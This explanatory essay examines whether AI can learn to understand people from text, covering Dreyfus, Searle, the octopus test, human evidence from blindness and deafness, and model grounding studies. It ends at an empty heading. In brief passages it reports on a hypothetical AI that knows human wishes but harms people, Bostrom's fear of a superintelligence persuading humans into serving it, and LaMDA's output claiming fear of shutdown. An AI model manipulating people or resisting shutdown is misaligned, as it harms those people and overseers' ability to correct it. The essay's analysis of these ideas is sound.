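# Can AI learn to understand people from text? The skeptical arguments and the evidence

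## The skeptical arguments and what each one predicted

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next fragment of a text, which may be a word or part of a word. The network assigns a probability to every fragment that might follow a given passage. A training procedure compares those probabilities with the fragment the writer actually used, then adjusts the network's internal numbers to make that fragment slightly more probable. Developers repeat this step over an enormous quantity of text. This first and largest stage of training, called pretraining, produces a base model, which will continue any text it receives but has no particular tendency to answer questions.

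Next, in post-training, developers train the base model further on examples of good answers, on human ratings of its output, or on tasks whose answers a computer can check, to shape how it behaves. Reasoning models learn at this stage to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Pretraining on text involves no faces or voices, and the network takes part in no conversations. Post-training adds limited contact with people, often through their ratings.

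Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to attribute beliefs, wants and feelings to others and to use them to predict or explain what they do. The best-known test is the false-belief task. In one version, Anna puts her chocolate in a cupboard and goes out, and while she is away her brother moves it to the fridge. Participants are asked where Anna will look when she comes back. Adults say the cupboard, because Anna thinks the chocolate is still there, but many three-year-olds say the fridge, because that is where it is.

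Most arguments that a machine could not learn to understand people, or could not learn to do so from text, are older than language models. The philosophers who made the early ones, in 1972 and 1980, were thinking of programs whose rules people wrote by hand. Only one of the arguments below, from 2020, is directly about language models. An older objection may therefore contain some claims about hand-written programs and others that apply to any machine, and these need to be judged separately.

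### Four things "understanding people" can mean

Someone who understands people may be good at predicting what they will think, feel, say or do. An insurer can do this for thousands of drivers without meeting any of them. Influencing people is a different ability. A toddler strongly influences its parents with little idea of what they are thinking. A third thing is experience, which means having been hungry, ashamed or in love oneself. A doctor who has never drunk alcohol may forecast the course of a patient's withdrawal very well without knowing what it is like. A fourth is sharing people's aims, which means wanting for them roughly what they want for themselves. A good swindler predicts and influences his victims and has felt most of what they feel, but he shares none of their aims.

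Knowing what people want differs from caring about it, and the debate most often goes wrong by confusing the two. Rob Bensinger's essay *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* (2013) argues that a system clever enough to work out exactly what someone meant by a wish may still have no motive to grant it. The programmer and essayist Maciej Cegłowski describes the same view in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk on his website, Idle Words. The standard example is a machine built to make paper clips, which could discuss Shakespeare intelligently and would still turn its listener into paper clips for the iron in his blood. Cegłowski rejects this view because he thinks complex minds are likely to have complex motivations. He may be right, but a swindler has complex motivations too, and he still harms his victims. A model's success at stating what people want is therefore evidence about its knowledge,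 and its aims remain a separate question.

### Bodies, needs and the jockey's mother

The embodiment objection is the claim that understanding people requires a body and senses like theirs. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus gave its classic statement in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He was criticizing digital computers as researchers then programmed them, to apply explicit rules to explicit facts.

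Part of Dreyfus's case is that people perceive a whole first and fill in the details afterwards. Someone who reaches for water and gets a mouthful of milk tastes neither for a moment. Once they expect milk, they can taste it and notice whether it is fresh or sour, whole or skimmed. The same haze on an apple looks like dust to a person who thinks the apple is wax and like moisture to one who thinks it is fresh. On this account, the body holds these expectations. To feel silk as silk, a person must be ready to move their hand in a certain way. A learner driver follows rules slowly and awkwardly until, at some point, the body takes over and the driving becomes fluent.

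Dreyfus's argument about relevance bears most directly on understanding people. He borrows an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor. A man is about to bet on a horse race when he reads in the obituary column that the jockey's mother died yesterday. He knows the jockey takes things hard, so he bets against the form. A computer might well store the fact that people often do less than their best after a death in the family, but nobody would have filed it under horse racing, because it bears on an unlimited number of other matters too. A machine that tested every stored fact for relevance would never finish, and one that left most of them out would sometimes miss the fact that decides the race. According to Taylor, the bettor avoids this problem because he has a general grasp of what it is to strain to win, hear good news, be jilted or look a fool in public, and that grasp lets him think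 of the ways a jockey's effort might fail.

Dreyfus traces this grasp back to need. Bodily needs, directly or indirectly, give people their sense of what they are doing and of what matters to it. Nor could a programmer simply write the needs down as a list of goals, because people often find out what they needed only when they get it. A man who falls in love did not need that particular woman beforehand. Afterwards he does, and he sees his earlier life as having lacked her. The argument then runs as follows:

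1. Acting intelligently in an everyday situation means picking out the relevant facts from an unlimited number of facts.
2. People do this without searching, because their purposes and concerns already organize what they notice.
3. Those purposes and concerns grow out of bodily needs and skills, which nobody can spell out fully as facts, goals and rules.
4. A digital computer has no such body, and it can use only what someone has made explicit.
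5. Therefore a digital computer cannot act intelligently in everyday situations, including those that turn on another person's grief or ambition.

The claim that a computer can use only what someone has made explicit fits the programs of 1972 but fits a language model poorly, because nobody wrote the model's rules and it has no file of labeled facts. This change in technology doesn't affect the claim that human concerns grow out of bodily needs, which is the part of the objection that still needs an answer.

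Dreyfus also made a prediction about speech recognition that proved wrong. He wrote that no one knew how to begin making a versatile machine that would type out what a speaker said, and that further progress was unlikely, because listeners hear the same sound waves as different speech sounds depending on the meaning they expect. Ordinary phones now take dictation from strangers. That counts against the idea that only a body can supply such expectations, but it is little evidence about whether a machine without a body can know what a bereavement does to a jockey. Dreyfus saw no reason in principle why someone could not build an artificial agent with a body, out of components sufficiently like those that make up a human being.

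### Symbols and what they are about

Grounding is the connection between words and the things, perceptions or actions they are about. The most famous argument about grounding is the Chinese room, from the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). It began with a story about a man who orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. If asked whether he ate the hamburger, any reader would know he did not, even though the story leaves this out. Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written a program that could answer such questions using a stored description of what normally happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that the program literally understood the story.

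Searle asks the reader to imagine him locked in a room, knowing no Chinese. He receives three batches of Chinese writing, along with English rules for matching shapes in one batch with shapes in another and for handing certain shapes back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call what he hands back answers. He gets so good at following the rules that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He has everything a computer gets from its program, yet he understands none of the Chinese and has no idea that the story is about a hamburger.

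Teaching notes on a later article of his, Southern Illinois University Edwardsville's *Searle*, set the reasoning out formally:

1. Computer programs are formal: they consist of symbols and rules for handling them (syntax).
2. Human minds have contents: their thoughts are about things (semantics).
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor suffices for it, since one and the same set of symbols and rules admits endlessly many interpretations.
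4. Therefore programs neither constitute minds nor suffice for them.

Searle denies only that something could understand solely because it runs the right program. In his view, a thinking thing also needs physical powers equivalent to those by which brains produce thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes the argument's aim more broadly, as showing that digital computers cannot understand language or think, now or in the future. Searle accepts that a machine could think, because he regards brains as machines, and he allows that Martians might think with brains made of quite different stuff.

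One reply Searle considers is that the man is only a part, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rulebook and do everything in his head, and still not understand Chinese. Another reply proposes putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle answers that some of the Chinese symbols would then come from the camera and some would move the legs, but the man in the room would know neither fact and would still be matching shapes. Dreyfus thinks a suitable body is what computers lack, but Searle thinks a camera connected to a program would only give it more symbols.

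Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), accepted that symbols need a connection to something outside themselves and asked how they could get it. He compared the problem to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more Chinese. He proposed connecting a basic set of symbols to the senses, so that the system can recognize the things they name, and building the other symbols by combining them. A creature that can recognize horses and stripes can then learn what a zebra is from words alone. Unlike Searle, Harnad therefore thought that the right kind of sensing robot would make real progress.

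Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them, and those intentions concern things outside language. They argue that a language model cannot learn this relation in pretraining, because it receives only the expressions.

They illustrate this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two people, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is superb at detecting statistical patterns, and in time it learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. This works for a while, since much of the chatter serves mainly to keep A company.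 Then A invents a coconut catapult and wants to discuss how to build one, and the octopus can manage only vague praise. Finally, A writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus cannot help because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

Unlike the Chinese room, the octopus thought experiment gives the grounding argument a prediction about behavior. Searle assumes flawless answers from the start, so no test score could count against his argument. Bender and Koller expect the answers to break down when a speaker needs help with a situation unlike anything the octopus has overheard, such as a bear attack. They also grant that the octopus can make small talk, which makes their argument harder to apply to understanding people, because small talk is a good part of social life. The octopus has also overheard only two people, while a language model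 has read text by millions, many of whom wrote about bears, so a situation that is new to the octopus may be familiar to the model.

### The cat that will not get into the carrier

A third argument raises the opposite worry, that an AI might be too intelligent to understand people. Cegłowski was answering the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others, who feared that a machine far more intelligent than humans would model their emotions and talk them into giving it what it wanted. He asks how the physicist Stephen Hawking would get his cat into a cat carrier. Hawking can model the cat in his mind and knows a lot about feline behavior, but he can't get the cat into the carrier if it doesn't want to go. Cegłowski concludes that if the gap in intelligence is big enough, there is no guarantee that a machine could "think like a human", any more than people can think like cats.

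The argument depends on a premise he states elsewhere in the talk. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. Intelligence may not resemble processor speed, where a faster machine can imitate any slower one. A smarter mind may be unable to imitate a less intelligent one built on different lines.
2. Even a thorough knowledge of another creature's behavior does not ensure that one can think like it or get it to cooperate.
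3. A machine far more intelligent than people might stand as far from them as people stand from cats.
4. Therefore such a machine might be unable to think like a human or to talk humans into things.

Cegłowski's argument is a fair warning against assuming that intelligence brings social skill, and its conclusion is modest, but the example doesn't fully support it. Hawking can predict that the cat will not get into the carrier. He fails to influence it, largely because nobody can reason with a cat, whereas people persuade each other every day. Cegłowski's stronger examples are less relevant. Einstein, who had the use of his arms, would have to resort to brute force and might still fail. In the 1930s the Australian army went after emus with machine guns mounted on trucks, and the birds scattered and got away. These examples are about controlling animals and have little to do with understanding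 them. People, unlike cats, have also left a vast written record of what they think and want.

This argument has one testable consequence. If a gap in intelligence makes a mind alien, models should at some point get worse at understanding people, or at least stop improving, as their general ability passes the human level.

### Childhood, practice and feedback

The practice objection is the claim that understanding people requires interacting with them and seeing how they respond. Cegłowski gives a version of it in the same talk, under the name "The Argument From Childhood":

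1. Intelligent creatures are born helpless and become intelligent only through a long period of interacting with the world and with others.
2. An AI would need such a period too, and the first one would have only humans to interact with.
3. Dealings with people and with the physical world unfold over seconds or longer, however fast the machine's hardware may be.
4. Therefore an AI would have to develop on a human timescale.

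Cegłowski adds that more intelligent animals take longer to develop, so people might have to babysit an AI for decades. He allows that a machine could develop faster, but says it is unclear how much faster. He also remarks in the talk that AI was succeeding by pouring massive amounts of data into relatively simple neural networks. That is in tension with his argument about development time, because a network can learn from a record of events without waiting for them to happen again.

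A stronger version of the objection comes from research on human expertise. Kaj Sotala reviews that research in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017) and concludes that practice builds skill only when it comes with feedback. Without feedback, people can repeat the same mistakes for years. Sotala reproduces a list by the psychologist James Shanteau (1992) that sorts occupations by how well their experienced members perform. The good performers include weather forecasters, chess masters, accountants, and judges of livestock, soil and grain. The poor performers include clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, counselors, court judges, parole officers, personnel selectors, student admissions staff and lie-detector examiners. Nine of the twelve occupations in the poor column consist mainly of assessing, treating or studying people.

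Shanteau attributes the difference to feedback. A weather forecaster faces the same task every day and soon learns whether it rained. Intelligence analysts, whom Shanteau lists among the poor performers, face a different puzzle each time and may never find out who was right. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009), whom Sotala also cites, add that practice helps only if there are stable relations between the cues an expert can see and what happens next.

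In its strong form, the practice objection holds that judging people well takes prompt, clear feedback on one's own judgments. Professionals who meet people all day often don't get that feedback, and they judge badly. A system that only reads is even worse off, since it cannot say something to a person and watch the effect. So it would have to try things out on people many times, which would be slow and conspicuous. Cegłowski says a system would need company and time, but he never mentions experiments. Bill Hibbard (2016), as Sotala reports him, comes closer to the strong form, arguing that knowledge requires interaction with the world, which takes time.

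However, Shanteau's list counts against the idea that people learn to understand others just by living among them. A parole officer grew up among people and then spent years meeting offenders face to face, but still judges them poorly because reliable reports of how each case turned out are missing. The list also suggests that an AI would not have to be very accurate to match human professionals, at least in judging strangers.

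Sotala does not accept the strong form either, because feedback can come from static material. Chess players spend more time studying published games than playing live opponents. They guess the grandmaster's next move, then look it up. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, learned from records of human games and from playing against itself. Sotala concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because a computer can simulate Go exactly but not people, so it needs outside data to check its picture of them. That data could come from forums, mailing lists, blogs and videos, which hold a huge amount of recorded social interaction. Pretraining resembles the chess exercise, since each guess is followed at once by the right answer. But the records only show how people responded to what others said to them. A system that learns only by reading gets no feedback on how a particular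 person responds to a sentence it has just composed.

### What would count against each argument

The arguments deny different things, so the same finding can damage one and leave another untouched.

| Argument | What it denies or doubts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Embodiment (Dreyfus) | Having human concerns, and therefore predicting people in open-ended situations | A system with no body spots the telling human fact, like the jockey's bereavement, in cases nobody prepared it for |
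| Chinese room (Searle) | Grasping what any word is about; nothing about prediction or influence | No behavior; only a reason to think that running a program can by itself produce mental content |
| Octopus (Bender and Koller) | Knowing what speakers mean, and so helping them in new circumstances | A model that has learned only from text gives sound advice on an unfamiliar practical problem |
| Alien minds (Cegłowski) | Thinking like people, and influencing them, across a large gap in intelligence | Models go on improving at predicting and persuading people as their general ability rises past the human level |
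| Childhood (Cegłowski) | Learning to understand people quickly, or without growing up among them | A system learns to predict people from records, much faster than a child grows up |
| Feedback (from the research in Sotala) | Skilled judgment and influence without trying things out on people | A system with no feedback on its own attempts judges or persuades people as well as practiced humans do |

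The middle column doesn't mention shared aims, so refuting every one of these arguments would still leave open what a model wants, if it wants anything. Dreyfus does, however, treat experience as the source of the ability to predict. Good prediction by a machine without a body would therefore show that the ability can be acquired another way, but not that the machine had ever experienced anything like hunger.

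The old examples also no longer work as tests. Searle's burned hamburger story and the standard false-belief stories appear in many textbooks, lecture notes and web pages, so a model that answers questions about them correctly may only be repeating what it has read. A correct answer counts against the skeptics only if the model could not have read it in its training text, so researchers rely heavily on altered test items. These are standard questions with a small change, often one that makes the familiar answer wrong.

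## Why text carries information about minds and bodies

Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting what comes next. If the model learns something about what people believe or feel, it must be because this knowledge makes some words easier to predict. Simple arithmetic shows how much the knowledge improves prediction, and why a small model might never learn it.

### What the prediction score rewards

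Developers score each guess with a number called the loss. If every fragment of text is a whole word, for simplicity, then

loss = −ln p(next word)

where p is the probability the model gave to the word the writer actually used, and ln is the natural logarithm. Certainty about the right word (p = 1) gives a loss of 0. The loss grows without limit as p falls toward 0, and training adjusts the network to lower the average over all the words it sees.

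In an invented story, Maria hides a letter in the piano stool and goes to church. While she is out, her aunt finds the letter and moves it to the desk. Maria comes home, waits until she is alone, and goes to get her letter out of the … The next word is "stool." A model that tracks both hiding places but not Maria's belief might give "stool" and "desk" a probability of 0.5 each, for a loss of 0.693. A model that tracks her belief might give "stool" 0.95, for a loss of 0.051. A model that tracks only the letter's real location would make the same mistake as many three-year-olds. If it gave "desk" 0.95 and "stool" 0.05, its loss would be 3.0.

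Raising the probability of the correct word from 0.5 to 0.95 lowers the loss on that word by 0.642. If one word in 10,000 is of this kind, the average loss falls by 0.642 ÷ 10,000, or about 0.00006 per word. A rule of grammar that lowered the loss by 0.1 on every tenth word would lower the average by 0.01 per word, more than 150 times as much. Training tends to make the large and frequent improvements first, and a small network may run out of capacity before it learns to handle cases like Maria's. A large network trained on a trillion words would have a hundred million such cases to learn from. So the ability might well appear only in large, well-trained models, and the average loss would barely change when it did.

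The figure of one in 10,000 is made up, and the real one could be much higher. People's beliefs also help to predict who will ask a question, tell a lie or sound surprised. Text carries information about bodies too. For example, someone who has just burned her tongue will probably blow on the next spoonful.

The loss depends only on the probability, not on how the model arrived at it. A crude rule such as "people look where they last put things" would also give a probability of 0.95 here, though it would fail if the aunt had phoned Maria to confess. The arithmetic therefore shows that good guesses about beliefs lower the loss. Experiments are needed to tell whether a given model makes those guesses by keeping track of beliefs or by some shortcut.

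### Learning from other people's attempts

Sotala answered the practice objection by arguing that written records of other people's dealings can supply the feedback. These records include letters and their replies, price negotiations, and forum threads where someone asks for advice and returns a week later to report how it went. A model can read more of these exchanges than any salesman or therapist could experience firsthand.

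However, text can show that a response followed a message without showing that the message caused it. Suppose a furniture shop has answered 1,000 complaints, some with a long apology and some with a brief note, and a model reads all the correspondence. The invented figures below give the share of customers who wrote back angrily.

| Complaint | After a long apology | After a brief note |
|---|---|---|
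| Serious fault | 180 of 300 (60%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Minor fault | 10 of 100 (10%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| All complaints | 190 of 400 (47.5%) | 180 of 600 (30%) |

Apologizing helped with both serious and minor faults. Yet across all the letters, 47.5% of the customers who got an apology were angry afterwards, compared with only 30% of the others, because the shop mostly apologized for serious faults. If it had tossed a coin to decide which customers got an apology, about 30% of those who got one would have been angry (0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10%), compared with 44% of the rest (0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 20%). In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the letters give P(anger | apology), and the coin toss would give P(anger | do(apology)). The first is enough for guessing how an old exchange ended, but someone deciding what to write needs the second.

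When a complaint to a shop describes the fault, a careful reader can often compare it with complaints about similarly serious faults. A model that predicts the shop's reply from the complaint may do much the same. This comparison can't account for things the shop knew but never wrote down, such as a furious phone call the day before.

Published experiments help more because when researchers assign messages at random, only chance can link hidden facts about the recipients to the message they get. A model can then learn a message's causal effect by reading the report. But reports usually give an average effect, and a particular customer may react the other way. Journals also favor striking results, so published effects tend to look bigger than they are. And no report can cover a message that nobody has written before. So in theory the practice objection remains strong for new messages to particular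 people, but it is much weaker for common human reactions, which other people have already provoked and described.

### Color without sight

People blind from birth have had to learn part of what they know through words. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, a review of experiments on the role of the senses in thought, reports that their knowledge strongly resembles that of sighted people, even for objects and events that the sighted usually learn about by looking. The review contrasts this with Aristotle's view that thinking is impossible without mental images.

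Color is the hardest case, because nobody can touch, smell or taste it. Someone blind from birth can learn about it only from what others say. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that many blind people can tell that red is closer to orange than to green, know that colors form a circle, and can reason about why things have the colors they do.

Blind and sighted people agree less consistently about the colors of particular things. *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* notes that they agree more about natural kinds, such as bananas, and objects whose color serves a function, such as stop signs, than about other manufactured objects. One plausible reason is that people explain why stop signs are red but rarely mention the color of a mug, which can be any color. If so, a learner who depends on language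 will know best what speakers find worth explaining, and may miss details that speakers leave out because everyone can see them.

This is good evidence that words can stand in for a missing sense, but blind people have all their other senses. They can get a rough idea of sight by comparing it with those senses and from what sighted people say about it. They have also spent their lives among people who answer their questions. A model trained on text alone has neither advantage, so the findings about blindness make it more believable that such a model could learn about color, but they don't settle whether it does.

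### False beliefs and late language

Most deaf children have hearing parents who do not sign, so they may watch people all day for years with little access to language. If people learned about beliefs mainly by watching each other, this lack of language should hardly affect how well these children understand beliefs.

Access to language matters a good deal when children learn to reason about other people's minds. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* (Meristo and Surian, 2025) reviews decades of research that began with Peterson and Siegal (1995), who acted out a false-belief story with toys for 26 deaf Australian children, whose average age was ten and a half. Only 35% passed both versions, although hearing children usually pass at four or five. The two children who had deaf parents who signed did well.

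In a follow-up, Peterson and Siegal gave 59 deaf children three false-belief tasks. In one, a sweets box turned out to hold pencils, and the children had to say what a friend who had not looked inside would expect to find. The 34 late signers, who had hearing families and learned to sign only later, passed an average of 1.44 of the three tasks. Eleven native signers, who had signed at home with deaf relatives, passed 2.73. Fourteen less severely deaf children who used speech passed 2.21, and hearing children of four and a half passed 2.52. The deaf groups did not differ reliably in age, non-verbal intelligence or teachers' ratings of their language, so deafness itself can't explain the late signers' lower scores. Early access to spoken language seems to help as well. Meristo and Surian describe 25 deaf children who got cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve directly, at about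 one year old. On a six-item scale of theory of mind, they scored 3.80 and hearing children of the same age scored 3.96, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Some of the evidence comes from Nicaragua, which had no schools for the deaf until the late 1970s. Most deaf children there grew up without a language. When the authorities brought some of them together at a school in Managua, the teachers tried to teach them lip-reading and how to finger-spell Spanish words. The children learned little Spanish, but they invented a sign language on the playground. Each new intake of children made it richer, though signs for thinking and knowing came late.

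Morgan and Kegl (2006) tested 22 signers of this language with cartoons. In one, a boy feels a tug on his fishing line and thinks he has caught a fish, but he has hooked an old boot. The participant points to a picture of what the boy has in mind. Ten of the 11 who had learned to sign before age ten passed, compared with four of the 11 who had learned after twelve. Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language promotes false-belief understanding*, followed adults and adolescents for two years. Their test, as Scientific American describes it, was a picture story in which one boy moves a toy from under a bed while his friend is out of the room. Participants chose the last picture, showing the friend looking either in the old place or in the new one. Adults who had learned the earliest form of the language used few signs for mental states and failed. Those whose language grew over the two years also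 improved on the test.

Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, tried to rule out the possibility that people with little language fail such tests only because the tests are hard to explain to them. They tested four Nicaraguan homesigners aged 26 to 35, deaf people who had never learned a spoken or signed language and communicated with their families in gestures they had made up. Each participant saw three plates holding one, two and four cookies, chose the plate of four, and discovered that those four were convincing fakes. Then a newcomer who didn't know about the fakes entered, and the participant could earn money by predicting which plate the newcomer would want. All four homesigners wrongly predicted the plate with two real cookies. They also failed a similar game with a matchbox that held a key, yet they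 could easily identify what a person across the table was looking at.

The homesigners plainly remembered the trick, because their own knowledge of the fakes caused their mistakes. They also did not seem to have a general problem with out-of-date information, since they did as well as people who had a language when the test concerned a photograph that no longer matched the scene. *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not* (Gagne, Goico and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar contrast in adult homesigners, who succeed on tasks about what another person sees but show only limited understanding of false beliefs.

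But four homesigners is a very small sample, and they had hardly been to school. Gagne and Coppola also tested eight hearing Nicaraguans who had spoken Spanish from birth but had little or no schooling. Only four of the eight passed the cookie game and three passed the matchbox game, so language alone does not guarantee success. Of six people who had helped to create the sign language, three passed the cookie game and one passed the matchbox game. Five of those six had played the same kind of game in an earlier study, and their scores had not improved after ten more years of living among people.

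In *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects* (2023), the philosopher Endre Begby doubts that any of this reveals a lack of social understanding. He points out that in daily life homesigners make sure they have someone's eye before they gesture, and repeat or change the gesture if the other person looks puzzled, so they are monitoring what others have and have not grasped. Begby thinks that researchers put too much trust in a single laboratory test, and that calling late signers socially impaired stigmatizes them for no good reason. He is right that the tests capture only part of social life. But even on his reading, we still need to explain why people who can do all this bet on the wrong plate of cookies. Much everyday sensitivity to others may develop without language, and language may add the ability to work out step by step what follows from a belief one knows to be false.

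Grammar may be part of why text carries information about minds. Text is full of sentences like "Maria thinks that the letter is in the stool", which can be true even when the letter is somewhere else. Few other constructions let a speaker put a false statement inside a true sentence so easily. Among deaf children, vocabulary and understanding of this construction predict success on false-belief tests, even when the test uses hardly any words, according to *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*.

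Still, the deaf children who did well had conversations, which differ from reading. In a study in Estonia and Sweden that Meristo and Surian describe, native signers at schools that taught in both sign and speech scored 6.59 out of 8 on a set of theory-of-mind tasks, about the same as hearing children (6.56). Native signers at schools that relied on speech and lip-reading scored 4.46, no better than late signers. Good language from birth was apparently not enough without people to talk to at school. A defender of the practice objection could fairly cite this result. The Nicaraguan evidence can't rebut it, because it shows that watching others is a poor substitute for language but doesn't test whether language can make up for a lack of company.

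Meristo, Surian and Strid (2024), in *False belief understanding in deaf children*, tested thirty children aged four to eight, some with cochlear implants and some with normal hearing. The children with implants did better than chance when a researcher told them a false-belief story in words, but not on two versions without words. A child can apparently answer the spoken question correctly and still not follow the same situation when it is shown without words, so a model's success with written stories may not carry over to other settings.

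### What models recover about the senses

Human learners always have some bodily experience to draw on. Language models come much closer to having only words, and researchers can ask them the same questions they ask people. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, asked four models to rate about 4,400 English words on 18 scales. Seven scales were general, such as how pleasant or exciting the thing is. Six concerned the senses (touch, hearing, smell, taste, sight and sensations inside the body). Five concerned movement, such as how much a person experiences a flower through actions of the hand or torso. The human ratings used for comparison came from two surveys, with 829 and 3,500 participants.

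People disagree about such things too, so Xu and colleagues compared the agreement between a model and a person with the agreement between two people. The table gives the number of scales on which they found no credible evidence that the model did worse.

| Model | Training data | General scales (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
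| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The two models trained only on text did well at judging how pleasant a word's meaning is, but fell short of the human standard on every scale for the senses and for movement. On movement, PaLM's agreement with individual people clustered around zero. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may seldom describe what their limbs are doing, or that knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body than knowledge of color does. More text describing movement would help if the first explanation is right, but not if the second is.

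GPT-4's results are harder to interpret because it was trained on images as well as text. Its ratings for touch and for the use of the hands and arms agreed with individual people's ratings better than those people agreed with each other. Among the senses, agreement was weakest for hearing. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely connected with sight, and this connection accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement across scales. Images may well teach a model something about touch, since a photograph can show that a peach is fuzzy. But GPT-4 also differs from GPT-3.5 in other ways, and outsiders know too little about how OpenAI trained either model to isolate the effect of the images.

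These models are now several generations old. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 newer ones, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It used a rating task similar to Xu and colleagues' and a freer task in which participants listed whatever properties or situations an abstract word brought to mind. For "art," a person might list a favorite concert or a feeling of awe. The researchers sorted the answers into types, including sensations and movements, inner states, social matters and word associations, then checked whether the models used each type for the same words as people did.

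On the rating task, the best model's correlation with people was about 0.76. Perfect agreement would be 1, but scatter in the human ratings limits the correlation to about 0.87. Larger models did better. On the free task, no model got above 0.38, while two groups of people would agree at about 0.97, and larger models were no better than small ones. The human answers came from German speakers, and the researchers gave the models English translations, which might have lowered their scores. But a different set of words from another study gave almost the same result, 0.37 against 0.92. The models agreed with each other far more than with people. They gave too many word associations and too few feelings.

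So a current model can rate "justice" as closely tied to emotion when asked, but its free lists are more like dictionary entries. It may still have the knowledge, just as someone who knows how a funeral feels may define the word as a ceremony for the dead. Post-training seems partly responsible, since Chlapanis and colleagues found that base models were moderately closer to people. Rewording the request did not close the gap. The ratings damage the embodiment objection more than the free lists do, because they show that a good deal of what people feel about words can be recovered without a body. The free lists show that models organize this knowledge differently from people, which could matter when nobody asks about feelings.

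### Do these patterns amount to grounding?

The octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment could not learn what words are about because it had only the words. Some philosophers accept that models lack understanding but think this explanation is wrong. Durt, Froese and Fuchs begin *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use* with a pandemic survey question that asked people whether they had had any strange or unfamiliar experiences. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, gave an answer that is easy to sympathize with, describing growing anxiety and intrusive thoughts about the virus.

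Durt and colleagues reject the older skeptics' assumption that only a being that understands can produce sensible language. If that were true, sensible output from a machine would prove that the machine understands, contrary to what the skeptics claim. Following the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, Durt and colleagues hold that one can usually explain a word's meaning by describing how people use it as they work, quarrel, console each other and so on. This use leaves regular patterns in writing. A model can extract and recombine these patterns, and readers, who have lives of their own, supply the rest.

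Durt and colleagues compare language to a glove that generations of moving hands have shaped, and that now guides the hand of each speaker who puts it on. A language model is the same glove with a motor inside instead of a hand. Their best example is LaMDA, a Google model that generated a claim to have a very deep fear of being shut down. The engineer chatting with it concluded that it was sentient. They point out that the computer afraid of being switched off is an old cliché, as in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and that confessing to a "very deep" fear one has never mentioned before is also a cliché. In their view, the success of models shows how much of human talk is formulaic. They concede more than most skeptics do. Models often seem to pick out the relevant facts, which Dreyfus thought impossible, and they see no reason why this ability should stop improving.

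Their opponents think the same patterns are something closer to knowledge. Durt and colleagues quote one of them, the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas, as holding that "statistics do amount to understanding." One argument for this view comes from translation. A program can place every word of a language at a point in a space, so that words people use in similar ways lie close together. The layouts for two languages are often so similar that a program can line them up and translate between them without a dictionary or translated texts to learn from. This works because speakers of both languages live in the same world and talk about the same things. If the layout of words also resembles the layout of the things people perceive, a program could line up words with perceptions in the same way, and the words would then be about something.

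Bender and Koller had imagined almost exactly this case. They thought that a system given a mass of English text and a mass of photographs, with nothing to connect the two, could not say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Their opponents reply that the two collections are already connected by their similar shapes. Some evidence supports this similarity. Chlapanis and colleagues note that Abdou and colleagues (2021) recovered part of the structure of human color perception from models that had learned only from text. But when the opponents first made the argument, they could point only to programs that started with a few labeled pairs, and they conjectured that programs could eventually do without them. Similar shapes can also match in more than one way. A perfectly even color circle fits onto itself however it is turned, so shape alone would not show which word goes with red. Matching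 by shape works only where the layout is irregular enough to fit in a single way. It has least to offer for movement, where text-only models' ratings resemble people's so little.

Durt and colleagues deny that models understand, partly because, they say, models produce text without any subjective life. Daniel Dennett, in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), had accused Searle of confusing understanding with the awareness of understanding. People drive to work while thinking about something else and arrive with no memory of the junctions, yet they evidently took in the traffic lights. Perhaps they can take in sentences the same way. The example is less helpful for a machine, because the driver was awake and had once learned to drive with full attention. But it does show that a lack of experience, even if one could establish it, would not be enough to prove that models don't understand.

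Both sides agree that the way people live shapes what they write, and that a model can capture some of that shape. Durt and colleagues think that the written record is incomplete and distorted, and that a system with no life of its own can only rearrange it. Their opponents think that enough of the world comes through for words to refer to things. Researchers can measure how much comes through, scale by scale, as Xu and colleagues did. But Durt and colleagues, like Searle, do not expect models to fail at any particular task, so no test score can refute their claim that there is no understanding behind the words. Scores can show, more narrowly, whether a model has learned only how a story usually goes, or also what follows when a detail changes, such as when the aunt telephones Maria before she gets home.

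## Story tests of belief, intention and feeling

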